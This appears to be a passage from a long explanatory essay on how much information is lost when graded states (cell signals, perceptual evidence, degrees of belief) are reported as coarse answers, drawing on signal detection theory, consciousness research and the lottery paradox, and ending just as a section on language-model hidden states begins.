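An observer can partly correct for a cell's characteristics without knowing them in advance. Andrews and Brent divided each cell's yellow brightness by its cyan brightness, which did not respond to pheromone but was higher in cells that made more protein overall. This raised the capacity for a randomly chosen cell from 1.35 to 2.01 bits. In the example with dim and bright cells, if the reference brightness were 1 in dim cells and 2 in bright ones, the ratio would identify all four concentrations. The reference alone carries no information about the concentration, but it resolves the ambiguity in the other reading. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the ratio uses a second measurement.

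A simulation of engineered immune cells gives a similar estimate of how much differences between cells reduce the information they transmit. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of a Model of CAR-4-1BB-Mediated NFκB Activation*, letting the amounts of NF-κB and its inhibitor vary between cells lowered the capacity of the absolute response by about one bit at every noise level tested.

Whether a yeast cell makes such a comparison is unknown. Without one, a cell might be unable to interpret its own level of gene expression, and a precise response would then be of little use. Andrews and Brent note that yeast cells do choose the partner with the strongest pheromone signal, so they must have some way of using precise information, possibly an internal reference.

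### Following responses over time

*Multiplexing information flow through dynamic signalling systems* (Minas, Woodcock and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier estimates for NF-κB as about 1 bit when the response is measured at a single moment, about 1.5 bits when it is followed over time, and up to 1.7 bits when differences between cells are also taken into account. Much of the benefit of following the response over time may be limited to strong signals, since *Information-theoretic analysis of multivariate single-cell signaling responses* reports that doing so strongly improved discrimination only between high TNF concentrations.

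Cheong and colleagues estimated that adding up NF-κB activity over about ten hours could yield 1.64 ± 0.36 bits. The gain was modest because each cell's activity fluctuated little over time, and averaging doesn't remove lasting differences between cells. Comparing an early and a late measurement of the same cell could add about half a bit.

The estimates also depend on the statistical method. *ALICE* (2026), which introduces a new estimator of mutual information, gives 1.12–1.16 bits for the best single image in a set of cell recordings, 1.34 for the first nine images together, and only about 1.05 for the complete recording. The complete recording includes the first nine images, so it can't contain less information than they do, and the lower figure must be an estimation error.

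Cells can transmit much more information about the timing of a signal than about its strength. In *The MAPK/ERK channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour* (2023), Nałęcz-Jawecki, Gagliardi and colleagues engineered human breast cells so that flashes of light activated a growth-factor receptor. They sent flashes at random intervals and used an algorithm to reconstruct the times from each cell's response, usually to within a minute. The rate was highest when flashes were 30 minutes apart on average, at about 7 bits per hour, or 3.5 bits per flash. This is also a lower bound, because the algorithm may have missed information in the response. Each flash was either present or absent, so the information was in the intervals between flashes, as it is with a nerve cell's spikes.

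## People asked whether they saw something

People who look for a faint flash of light may have weak or strong evidence that it appeared, but experimenters often ask them only whether they saw it. Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how graded evidence leads to a yes or no answer. The state is the strength of the evidence in the person's brain, and the readout is the answer. The target is the flash in the simplest experiments, but in others it is the person's experience, which nobody else can check.

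### Evidence and criterion

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, represents all the evidence on one trial by a single number. The number varies even when the flash stays the same, partly because nerve cells respond differently each time. In the standard model, it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Its mean is μN when there is no flash and a higher value, μS, when there is one. The person's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

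d′ = (μS − μN)/σ.

The person says yes if the evidence exceeds a criterion. A yes to a real flash is a hit, and a yes when there was no flash is a false alarm. The two distributions overlap, so lowering the criterion produces more of both. The table shows three criteria, in standard deviations above μN, for a person with a d′ of 1 when half the trials contain a flash.

| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | Information about the flash (bits) |
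|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−0.5) | 93% | 69% | 0.07 |
| Neutral (0.5) | 69% | 31% | 0.11 |
| Strict (1.5) | 31% | 7% | 0.07 |

On 62% of trials, the evidence falls between the lenient and strict criteria, so a lenient person and a strict person would give opposite answers to the same evidence. Heeger's lecture, also titled *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two equally trained radiologists looking at the same scan. One worries about missing a tumour and says yes to weak evidence, while the other worries about unnecessary surgery and says no.

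A single answer therefore depends on both the person's state and their policy for reporting it. Psychologists use the term "response bias" for a policy that favours one answer, and language models can also have this bias.

Over many trials, an experimenter can separate sensitivity from bias, but only by including trials without a flash. If z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it, then

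d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

In one of Landy's examples, a person says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and 21 of 60 without one. This gives a d′ of 0.784 + 0.385, or about 1.17. The criterion is 0.385, a little below the neutral value of 0.58, so the person slightly favours yes. The same hit rate could occur at any sensitivity, depending on the criterion.

A bias can be reasonable. Landy derives the criterion that gives the best average payoff:

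c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × [ln(P(N)/P(S)) + ln V].

P(S) and P(N) are the probabilities of a signal and of no signal. V is the benefit of answering correctly rather than incorrectly when there is no signal, divided by the corresponding benefit when there is one. Suppose d′ is 1, both kinds of correct answer are equally valuable, and a flash appears on one trial in ten. The best criterion is then 0.5 + ln 9, or about 2.7, and the person should say no to about 96% of the flashes. If flashes appeared on nine trials in ten, the same person should say yes to more than 99% of them, although each flash would provide the same evidence as before. Landy reports that people usually move their criterion in the right direction, but not as far as the value this formula gives.

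### What confidence ratings recover

When a flash has a 50% chance of appearing, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about it. A person with a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion answers correctly 69% of the time, which leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty, so the answer carries 0.11 bits. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, calculates that an ideal confidence judgement would add 0.052 bits. The total, about 0.16 bits, is all the information the evidence contains about the flash. A yes or no keeps about two thirds of it, slightly more than the 2/π (about 64%) that the sign of a very weak voltage keeps.

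Confidence ratings recover more information because each boundary between two ratings is another criterion. As Landy explains, an experimenter can treat five ratings as four yes-or-no questions about the same evidence. Using all three criteria in the table would give four ratings, from "surely not" to "surely". A "surely" would be correct 82% of the time and a "probably" 61%. Together the four ratings carry 0.145 bits, about 90% of the information in the evidence.

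Real confidence ratings are usually less informative than this ideal. Dayan analysed an experiment by Shekhar and Rahnev in which 20 people saw a striped pattern for a tenth of a second, judged which way it tilted and rated their confidence. In the easiest condition, one participant was right on 855 of 998 trials. When Dayan split this person's ratings into high and low, the answers were right on 415 of the 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of the 578 low-confidence ones. The split therefore provided 0.094 bits of information about whether an answer was correct. Across participants, dividing the ratings more finely preserved more information, but the benefit levelled off well before the roughly 500 distinct ratings the scale allowed.

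How much information a bare answer loses also depends on how the evidence varies. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) compares people who answer a two-choice question correctly 70% of the time. The bare answer carries 0.12 bits in every case. If the evidence is normally distributed, the answer and an ideal confidence rating together carry 0.18 bits. If people know the answer 40% of the time and guess otherwise, as they might in a quiz, the two together carry 0.4 bits. The bare answer loses 70% of that information because it doesn't distinguish knowledge from a guess. Reporting an all-or-none state with a single yes or no can therefore lose more information than reporting a graded state the same way.

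### Whether awareness is graded

An experimenter who asks someone about a flash knows whether it appeared but has no independent record of what the person experienced. Researchers still disagree about whether visual awareness comes in degrees or is all-or-none. Global workspace theory supports the all-or-none view. It holds that people become aware of something when brain activity representing it spreads widely and becomes available to many processes at once.

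*Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (Sergent and Dehaene, 2004) tested its title question with the attentional blink, a brief period after people notice one target when they often miss a second. Participants rated the visibility of words on a 21-point scale with labels only at its ends, and they used the scale in an almost all-or-none way. During the blink, they either identified a word as well as they did at other times or did not detect it at all.

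Del Cul and colleagues found a similar pattern with digits in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (2007). They followed each digit with a mask, a second image that makes the first harder to see. Visibility ratings exceeded a quarter of the scale on 0.3% of trials with no digit and on 97.4% of trials with the longest delay between digit and mask. At intermediate delays, the ratings formed one group near zero and another near the maximum. Most of the change from "not seen" to "seen" occurred between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds.

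Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, challenged Sergent and Dehaene's conclusion by comparing ways of reporting. He and his colleagues favoured the four-step Perceptual Awareness Scale. To develop it, they had shown people simple shapes for 16 to 192 milliseconds and asked them to devise categories for how clearly they saw them. The participants generally agreed on four: not seen, a weak glimpse of something unidentifiable, an almost clear image and a clear image. The clearer the rating, the faster and more accurately people identified the shape.

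Later results also conflict. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* (2021) lists studies that found intermediate ratings for masked shapes, moving dots and faint stripes. Even Sergent and Dehaene found them for masked words, and a follow-up by Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn found them for words during the attentional blink.

Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, proposed that both sides could be right because awareness of simple features such as colour is graded, while awareness of complex properties such as a word's meaning is all-or-none. This would explain why shapes and moving dots often produced intermediate ratings while digits did not. It does not easily explain the intermediate ratings for words, unless those participants were rating how the letters looked rather than what the words meant.

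Recordings of brain activity have not resolved the disagreement. Dehaene (2026) still presents results in which responses to seen and unseen words are the same at first, diverge suddenly after about 270 milliseconds and become all-or-none by about 440. But *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception* (2016) reports that early activity varied across the four steps of the awareness scale. It also notes that some earlier researchers had merged ratings from this scale into two groups, which made intermediate responses impossible to detect.

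### Why a yes-or-no question cannot settle the dispute

Suppose that showing a word for longer smoothly raises the proportion of people who say they saw it from 5% to 95%. Awareness could be graded, with longer displays pushing more people's experiences past their criterion for saying yes, or it could be all-or-none, with longer displays making a full experience more likely. The yes-or-no answers would be the same either way, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations, just as the average response of many cells cannot show whether each cell responds gradually.

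Ratings can partly test whether people have graded evidence or only two states, because they measure performance at several criteria. Landy describes a two-state alternative to the standard theory. It gives a person access only to a "detect" or "no-detect" state. Suppose such a person has 69% hits and 31% false alarms, the same as someone with graded evidence and a d′ of 1. If both become more willing to say yes, until their false alarms reach 65%, hits should rise to 92% with graded evidence but only 84% with two states. However, the test concerns the evidence people use to answer, which may differ from what they experience. Landy adds that the two states could result from graded evidence that the person cannot consciously access.

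A rating scale also cannot directly show whether awareness is graded. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* (2020) argues that current methods cannot separate graded awareness from all-or-none awareness of graded contents. For example, someone who sees each letter of a four-letter word either perfectly or not at all might see two letters and rate the word as half visible.

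The opposite mistake is also possible, because graded evidence can produce ratings that are nearly all at the ends of a scale. Suppose a person with a d′ of 1 gives an intermediate rating only when the evidence is within 0.05 standard deviations of the neutral criterion. Fewer than 4% of the ratings would be intermediate, and the rest would look all-or-none. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* found that a model with only continuous evidence described people's visibility ratings adequately. This is consistent with graded awareness but does not prove it.

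*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023) criticises the ambiguous wording of the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Its steps refer to "the stimulus" without naming a feature, so a person who saw the stimulus's colour clearly but not its shape has no obvious rating to choose. The highest step also requires "no doubt in one's answer", which mixes the clarity of an experience with confidence in a judgement.

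### What a "no" can leave out

People with blindsight have damage to the brain's primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often identify things there better than chance. Researchers have taken this as evidence of unconscious vision. In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), Overgaard and colleagues tested a patient known as GR using both yes-or-no questions and the four-step scale. When asked yes or no, she rarely said that she saw figures in the affected area, although she identified them better than chance. On the scale, she reported some weak experiences, so the researchers concluded that her conscious vision was degraded rather than absent.

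GR's results are only weak evidence for this interpretation. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (2016) points out that she completed only 33 trials, spread over 11 locations and three durations. Her "seen" answers might have come mainly from longer displays in less damaged parts of her visual field.

Evidence from people with normal vision is stronger. In inattentional blindness, people concentrating on one task fail to report an unexpected object in plain view. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) tested in five studies whether people who said they had noticed nothing could still answer questions about the object. As a group, they did better than chance on its location, colour and shape. Participants overall were also biased towards saying they had noticed nothing, so some "no" answers may have reflected a strict criterion for saying yes rather than a complete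 lack of awareness. But better-than-chance guesses do not prove awareness, since unconscious processing could also produce them.

### Choosing among several alternatives

Even a detailed and honest report may leave out information present at an earlier stage in the brain. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, tested how much sensory evidence reaches the stage at which people make deliberate decisions. They showed 32 people a grid of 49 coloured circles for half a second. One colour appeared 16 times and each of the other three appeared 11 times. In some blocks, participants chose the most common colour from all four. In others, they chose between the correct colour and one other, and learned which two colours were the options only after the circles disappeared.

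Yeon and Rahnev used the four-colour answers to estimate how strongly each colour registered in a person's senses. They then used two models to predict how well the same people would choose between two colours. In the first model, the decision stage receives the full evidence for every colour. In the second, it receives only the strongest colour and its strength.

The two models differ when the strongest colour is not among the choices. Suppose white is the correct answer, but random variation in the senses makes blue seem more common, and the person must choose between white and green. A person with a full copy can ignore blue and compare the other two, which usually favours white, while a person with only the summary has to guess because it contains nothing about white or green.

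Later experiments used either six symbols (ten people per experiment) or dots moving in three directions (11 people). In one of the symbol experiments, people who chose the wrong symbol sometimes got a second guess among the other five.

| Choice | Predicted from a full copy | Predicted from a summary | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two of four colours | 84.2% | 79.7% | 78.0% |
| Between two of six symbols | 77.5% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
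| Second guess among five symbols | 40.9% | 20.0% or 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Between two of three directions | 85.9% | 83.1% | 83.7% |

The summary model makes two predictions for the second guess, one for each strategy a person might use. A person guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. A person who remembered one symbol from the grid, other than the one already chosen, would be right 14 times out of 42, or 33.3%. The summary model was closer to the observed accuracy in all four experiments. For second guesses, this was true under either strategy, although the prediction based on memory was much closer than the one based on random guessing. The summary model also outperformed models in which the decision stage received the two or three strongest signals.

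The amount of information lost depends on the question, as it did with the four-value state. A person needs only the strongest signal to choose the most common of all the colours. The loss appears when a later question is about the weaker signals.

Yeon and Rahnev conclude that most of the sensory information is lost before the decision. But they did not measure this loss in bits, and the observed accuracy was only about 2 to 11 percentage points below the accuracy predicted from a full copy. They also inferred the sensory evidence from people's choices rather than measuring it in the brain. In *A novel behavioral paradigm reveals the nature of confidence computation*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) cautioned that conclusions about later processing are less certain because researchers do not know how the brain represents common test stimuli such as moving dots.

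Yeon and Rahnev say the summary model is probably too simple. Participants knew which colours were present, for example, and would have noticed a new one. The loss may also occur in short-term memory, because people had to answer after the display disappeared. Still, the results suggest that asking for more detail afterwards can recover only what reached the decision stage.

### When asking changes an emotion

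Asking people about a state can also change it. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, gave people a difficult mathematics task designed to make them angry or ashamed, and recorded their cardiovascular responses. Half the participants reported their emotions throughout the experiment, while the others completed a control questionnaire. In the anger condition, people who reported their emotions had a different pattern of cardiovascular responses from those who did not, but there was no significant difference in the shame condition.

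The control group also answered questions, so the difference in the anger condition probably came from reporting emotions. A person's report of anger could be accurate about how they felt while answering but misleading about how they would have felt if nobody had asked. The emotion reports alone could not have revealed this effect. Kassam and Mendes detected it because they also had cardiovascular recordings of people who did not report their emotions.

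Naming an emotion can also change the brain's response to it. In *Putting Feelings Into Words* (2007), Lieberman and colleagues showed people photographs of emotional faces. The amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional reactions, responded less when people chose a word for the emotion on a face than when they chose a name to match the person's gender. The participants labelled other people's expressions, so this is less direct evidence about reports of one's own feelings.

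## Degrees of belief reduced to belief or disbelief

When people rate their confidence in what they saw, the rating contains information that a yes or no answer would lose. Philosophers study the same conversion from graded to binary for beliefs about any subject. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for something certainly false to 1 for something certainly true, and a coherent person's credences obey the laws of probability. But people also simply believe things, such as that the shop is open. Here the state is the credence, the readout is belief or disbelief, and the target is usually whether the proposition is true.

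The simplest way to connect degrees of belief to belief is with a threshold. Richard Foley used the name "Lockean thesis", after John Locke, for the view that it is rational to believe a proposition when one's degree of belief in it is above some threshold. The threshold cannot be below one half, because a person could then rationally believe both that it will rain and that it won't.

### What a verdict loses

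Suppose a person's credences are always 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, all equally common. They are calibrated, so 90% of the propositions to which she gives 0.9 are true, and likewise for the others. Half of the propositions are true, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each. A credence of 0.1 or 0.9 reduces this to 0.47 bits, and a credence of 0.4 or 0.6 reduces it to 0.97. The average is 0.72, so her credence carries 0.28 bits of information about whether a proposition is true.

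Suppose a person's credences are well calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and she reports only whether each is above one half. Then 75% of the propositions she believes are true, as are 25% of those she disbelieves. Her report reduces the uncertainty about whether a proposition is true from 1 bit to 0.81 bits. It therefore provides 0.19 bits of information, about a third less than her exact credence would.

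Whether this matters depends on the decision. If she has to guess "true" or "false" and the stakes are even, the verdict is as good as the credence, since she can guess correctly 75% of the time with either. But suppose someone offers her a bet that wins 1 if the proposition is true and loses 4 if it is false, which is worth taking only when the probability of truth is above 0.8. If she knows her credence, she accepts when it is 0.9 and gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average. This happens a quarter of the time, so she earns an average of 0.125 per case. If she has only the verdict "believe", the bet would return 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 on average, so she does best to refuse every time and earns nothing.

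A threshold of 0.8 would correct her decision about the bet, but she would then guess less well. With a threshold this high, she can also suspend judgement when neither the proposition nor its negation is probable enough to believe.

| What the person reports | Bits about the truth | Correct guesses | Average earnings from the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 0.28 | 75% | 0.125 |
| Whether it is above 0.5 | 0.19 | 75% | 0 |
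| Whether it is above 0.8 | 0.17 | 70% | 0.125 |
| Believe, disbelieve or suspend, with a threshold of 0.8 | 0.27 | 70% | 0.125 |

The three-way report keeps 95% of the information, but guesses based on it are less accurate than guesses based on a two-way verdict that divides at one half, because the three-way report puts degrees of belief of 0.4 and 0.6 in the same category.

### Blackwell's theorem

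The statistician David Blackwell showed that signal A is at least as good as signal B for every decision, whatever the stakes and the prior probabilities, if and only if B is a garbling of A (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017, *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*). B is a garbling of A if someone could produce B from A, perhaps with added randomness, without looking at the target again.

Anyone who has the credence can work out the verdict and act on it, so the verdict is never better than the credence for any decision. It may be just as good for a particular decision, as it is for the guess, even though it is not sufficient for the truth. In the example, the verdict at one half is as good as the credence when a bet breaks even at a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. It is worse when the break-even point lies between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9, because the best choice then differs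 between two credences that share a verdict.

The other half of the theorem, that B is better for some decision if it is not a garbling of A, is harder to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for targets with two possibilities, such as true and false, and left the general case open. The theorem now covers any finite number of possibilities.

When there are two possibilities, we can compare signals by the credences they produce. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that the better signal spreads the credences further apart without changing their average. Someone who hears only the verdict at one half should have a credence of 0.25 or 0.75. The full report spreads 0.25 into 0.1 and 0.4, and 0.75 into 0.6 and 0.9. The verdict at 0.8 produces credences of 0.37 and 0.9. Neither verdict's pair of credences can be produced by spreading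 out the other's, so neither verdict is better for every decision, which agrees with the table.

By the data processing inequality, a garbled version of a signal never carries more bits about a target than the original. But a signal with fewer bits than another isn't necessarily a garbled version of it, since it can be more useful for a particular decision. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, one signal carries 0.66 bits about a three-valued target and another carries 0.31, but in one decision the second gives an average reward of 0.5 and the first only 0.375. Much of the first signal's information is about whether the target has the one value for which every choice has zero reward.

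### The lottery paradox

A threshold for belief can also lead to inconsistent beliefs when propositions are logically connected. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win, and a person believes any proposition in which her credence is above 0.99. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so she believes it, and she believes the same of every other ticket. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which she knows to be false.

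Her credence that a whole group of tickets will lose falls by 0.001 with each ticket added. It is 0.991 for the first nine tickets, so she believes that all nine will lose. For the first ten it is 0.990, which is not above the threshold. It is 0.5 for the first 500 and 0 for all 1,000. Each belief that a ticket will lose leaves out a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Only one ticket can win, so no two of these beliefs can both be wrong, and the chances of error add up to 1 over all the tickets.

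Raising the threshold does not prevent the contradiction, because a larger lottery still produces it. Lin and Kelly (2012) point out in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* that any lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets is large enough for a threshold of t. This means more than 100 tickets for a threshold of 0.99 and more than a million for 0.999999.

*Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a volume edited by Igor Douven, presents the paradox as a conflict between the Lockean thesis and two principles that seem equally plausible. The first is that if it is rational to believe each of two propositions, it is rational to believe both together. The second is that it is never rational to believe a contradiction. The conflict arises only when beliefs are combined, because a proposition that follows from a single belief is at least as probable as that belief and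 so also passes the threshold.

In David Makinson's preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each, the probability of at least one mistake is 95.1%. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, she believes all 300 claims and also that at least one of them is false.

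### An impossibility theorem

Perhaps a cleverer rule than a single threshold would avoid the problem. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, prove that no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every coherent set of credences.
2. The resulting beliefs are consistent and complete. They never contradict one another, and for every proposition the person believes either it or its negation.
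3. Whether the person believes a proposition depends only on her credence in that proposition. Dietrich and List call this propositionwise independence.
4. If she is already certain about everything, so that all her credences are 0 or 1, her beliefs match them.

The theorem covers any set of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the conjunction of any two, provided it has more than one uncertain proposition, not counting negations. A three-ticket lottery is enough to show the conflict. Under the second condition, there must always be exactly one ticket that the person believes will win.

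| Credences that tickets 1, 2 and 3 will win | What the conditions require |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | She must pick one ticket, say ticket 1. So she does not believe in ticket 3 at a credence of 1/3. |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | Her credence in ticket 1 has not changed, so she still believes it will win. So she does not believe in ticket 2 at 2/3. |
| 0, 2/3, 1/3 | She does not believe in ticket 2 at 2/3 or ticket 3 at 1/3, so she must believe in ticket 1 at a credence of 0. |
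| 0, 1, 0 | She is certain that ticket 2 will win, so she must not believe in ticket 1 at a credence of 0. |

The last two rows contradict each other, and the same argument works whichever ticket she picks first. The third condition is mainly responsible for the contradiction, because it requires her to carry each verdict over from one situation to another even though the credences in the competing tickets have changed.

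Dietrich and List reach the result through the theory of voting. They treat each possible world as a voter and a credence as the share of voters who accept a proposition. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and each of three propositions is true in a different pair of them. Each proposition then has two thirds of the "votes", but there is no world where all three are true. Majority voting in a committee can produce the same inconsistency. The theorem on beliefs and Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which rules out a perfect method of combining people's preferences, both follow from a more general result about combining judgements.

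Completeness is the obvious condition to drop, since people may suspend judgement. Dietrich and List prove that if beliefs must still be consistent and include everything that follows from them, the one remaining rule is to believe only what one is certain of. Under that rule, the person with four credences would suspend judgement every time, and her verdicts would carry no information. Dropping the fourth condition instead helps even less, because when the set of propositions is finite, the only rules left produce the same beliefs whatever the credences are.

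### Giving up closure under logic

A set of beliefs is closed under logic if it includes everything that follows from its members. One reply to the lottery paradox keeps the threshold and gives up closure. On this view, a person believes of each ticket that it will lose, but does not believe that they will all lose. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) argues that giving a conjunction a lower probability than its parts is not in general paradoxical. If two independent propositions each have a credence of 0.9, their conjunction has a credence of 0.81, so with a threshold of 0.85 a person would believe each proposition but not the conjunction.

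A high threshold still prevents contradictions within small sets of beliefs. If the threshold is 0.99, no 100 or fewer of the person's beliefs can contradict one another. Each has less than a 1% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is below 100%, and all of them could be true together. In Dietrich and List's general formula, a threshold of (k − 1)/k rules out any contradiction among k or fewer beliefs. This can guarantee complete consistency for a fixed set of propositions with limited logical connections, but in a large enough lottery the person has to accept that her beliefs are jointly inconsistent.

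In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looks for criteria for when to keep them. He calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, which one may still use with care. But a person must then go back to her credences before she can trust the conjunction of two beliefs. Lin and Kelly considered avoiding constant reference to probabilities one of the best reasons for having beliefs at all.

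### Leitgeb's stability theory

In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, Leitgeb (2014) keeps closure and consistency but gives up propositionwise independence. The threshold for belief depends on all of a person's credences instead of being fixed in advance. It equals the person's credence in a proposition that would stay more probable than not after they learned anything compatible with it.

Suppose someone has lost her keys, and her credences are 0.55 for her coat, 0.35 for her bag, 0.06 for her desk and 0.04 for her car. "Coat or bag" has a credence of 0.90 and is stable, because even the worst compatible news, that the keys are not in the coat, would lower its probability only to 0.35/0.45, or 78%. With a threshold of 0.90, she believes only "coat or bag" and everything that follows from it.

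Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, prove that threshold beliefs are closed under logic exactly when each possibility they leave open is more probable than all the excluded possibilities put together. Here the bag has a credence of 0.35, and the desk and car together have 0.10. This condition implies that beliefs which leave n possibilities open need a threshold above n/(n + 1), so 99 open possibilities require a threshold above 0.99.

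In a fair lottery, no ticket can meet this condition. Excluding even one ticket would require every other ticket to be more likely to win, but all are equally likely. So the person cannot believe that her ticket will lose, even if it is one of a million. This avoids the paradox but rules out a belief that most people would think reasonable. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life.

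Her beliefs also depend on how finely she divides the possibilities. If she adds the results of two fair coin tosses, each place for the keys splits into four equally likely cases. The bag's 0.35 becomes four cases of 0.0875, each less than the 0.10 for the desk and car. "Coat or bag" is no longer stable, and neither is anything else short of certainty. She therefore loses all her beliefs about the keys, even though the coin tosses are irrelevant to where the keys are. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends strongly on context in this way.

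### Lin and Kelly's odds rule

Lin and Kelly also give up propositionwise independence, but they compare the possible answers to a question. In the simplest version of their rule, the person rejects every answer that is less than a third as probable as the most probable one, and believes that the truth is among the rest. In the lost keys example, she rejects the desk and the car and believes "coat or bag". The two coin tosses make no difference, because they divide every answer's probability by four, which keeps the ratios the same. In a fair lottery she rejects no ticket, because every ticket is equally likely to win.

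They designed the rule to solve a problem with learning that a higher threshold cannot fix. Suppose ticket 1 has a 1/2 chance of winning and tickets 2 and 3 have 1/4 each. With a threshold of 3/4, a person believes that ticket 2 will lose and that ticket 3 will lose, and so concludes that ticket 1 will win. Then she learns that ticket 3 is out of the draw. The probability that ticket 1 will win rises to 2/3, yet she stops believing it will win, because 2/3 is below the threshold and the conclusion no longer follows from her other beliefs. An odds rule avoids this because ruling out one ticket does not change the ratio between the other tickets' chances, which stays at 2 to 1 for tickets 1 and 2.

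Under the odds rule, the order of plausibility among the answers is enough to predict how the person's beliefs will change when she rules some of them out. This order specifies which answers are more than three times as probable as which others. With three answers there are 19 possible orders, which take at most about 4.2 bits to record, whereas the exact credences would take infinitely many.

Reducing degrees of belief to belief or disbelief can violate a principle called Preservation, according to which new information that is compatible with a person's beliefs should not remove any of them. Suppose a person thinks that at most one of two friends owns a Ford. Her credence is 0.60 for the first friend, 0.25 for the second and 0.15 for neither, and she believes that one of them owns a Ford. If she learns that the first does not, the odds that the second does are only 5 to 3, and she stops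 believing that either does. Lin and Kelly think this is the right response, because the first friend was the main reason for the belief. They also prove that no sensible rule can agree with the standard way of updating probabilities while satisfying both Preservation and a companion principle, which limits new beliefs to what follows from the old ones and the new information.

More awkwardly, the person can believe something very improbable. If ticket 1 has a 4% chance of winning and 96 other tickets have a 1% chance each, every other ticket is less than a third as likely to win as ticket 1. She therefore believes that ticket 1 will win, although it has a 96% chance of losing. The same problem arises under a stricter ratio if there are more tickets.

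Her beliefs also depend on the question she asks. In a fair lottery of 1,000 tickets, she rejects none of them when she asks which will win, but when she asks whether ticket 7 will win, the odds are 999 to 1 against it and she believes it will lose. Lin and Kelly's companion paper, *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* (2012), proves that such rules become trivial if they must produce the same beliefs whatever the question.

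Dietrich and List think giving up propositionwise independence is the most palatable solution, with weaker logical requirements on belief as the main alternative. Either way, a verdict is harder to interpret on its own. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, "I believe it" means the speaker's credence is above 0.9. Under Leitgeb's theory or the odds rule, a listener would also need to know the speaker's other credences and the possibilities she had in mind to interpret the same statement.

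### Belief as a state of its own

All these replies assume that beliefs are a function of credences. Dietrich and List note that someone who dislikes every option might conclude that no simple relation exists. On one extreme view people have only credences, and on another they have only beliefs, some of which are about probabilities. A more moderate view is that people have both and neither determines the other.

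Purely statistical evidence gives some support to this view, and *The Lockean Thesis* (Silva, 2024) lists it among the problems for a threshold. A person may be 99.9% confident that her lottery ticket has lost, only because of the odds, and still not believe it until she sees the result. Yet she may believe a football score as soon as she reads it in a newspaper, even if she thinks newspapers misprint more than one score in a thousand. No fixed threshold allows her to believe the score but not that her ticket has lost, because she is less confident of the score.

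Treating belief as separate from credence doesn't explain why the two usually agree, and it doesn't solve the lottery paradox by itself. *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014) considers a position on which the two states are distinct, but a rational person must believe anything in which they have a high enough credence. That requirement brings the paradox back for rational people. To avoid the paradox, one must also loosen the requirement and then explain what makes a belief rational when a high credence does not.

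If belief is separate from credence, the difference between 0.28 and 0.19 bits no longer measures a loss in conversion, because nothing was converted. The 0.19 figure is correct only if the person believes whatever she gives a credence above one half. Otherwise her beliefs could carry more or less information about the truth than that, and one would have to check them against the facts. The data processing inequality and Blackwell's theorem would no longer guarantee that her credence is at least as informative or as useful as her belief. If she has the same credence in two propositions but believes only the one she heard from a witness, her belief carries information about her evidence that her credence lacks. Her statement "I believe it" could then report her belief accurately but be a poor guide to her confidence, which one would have to learn another way, such as by offering her bets.

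## What a language model's hidden states contain and what can be read from them

Researchers can copy every number inside a language model without changing it, whereas nobody can look inside a person to check the credence behind a stated belief. The numbers a neural network computes at an intermediate layer form a vector called a hidden state. The model's ordinary readout is a single word or part of a word. Complete access to a hidden state does not make its information easy to extract, and language models show this difference between access and extraction more clearly than any of the earlier cases.

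### From text to one token

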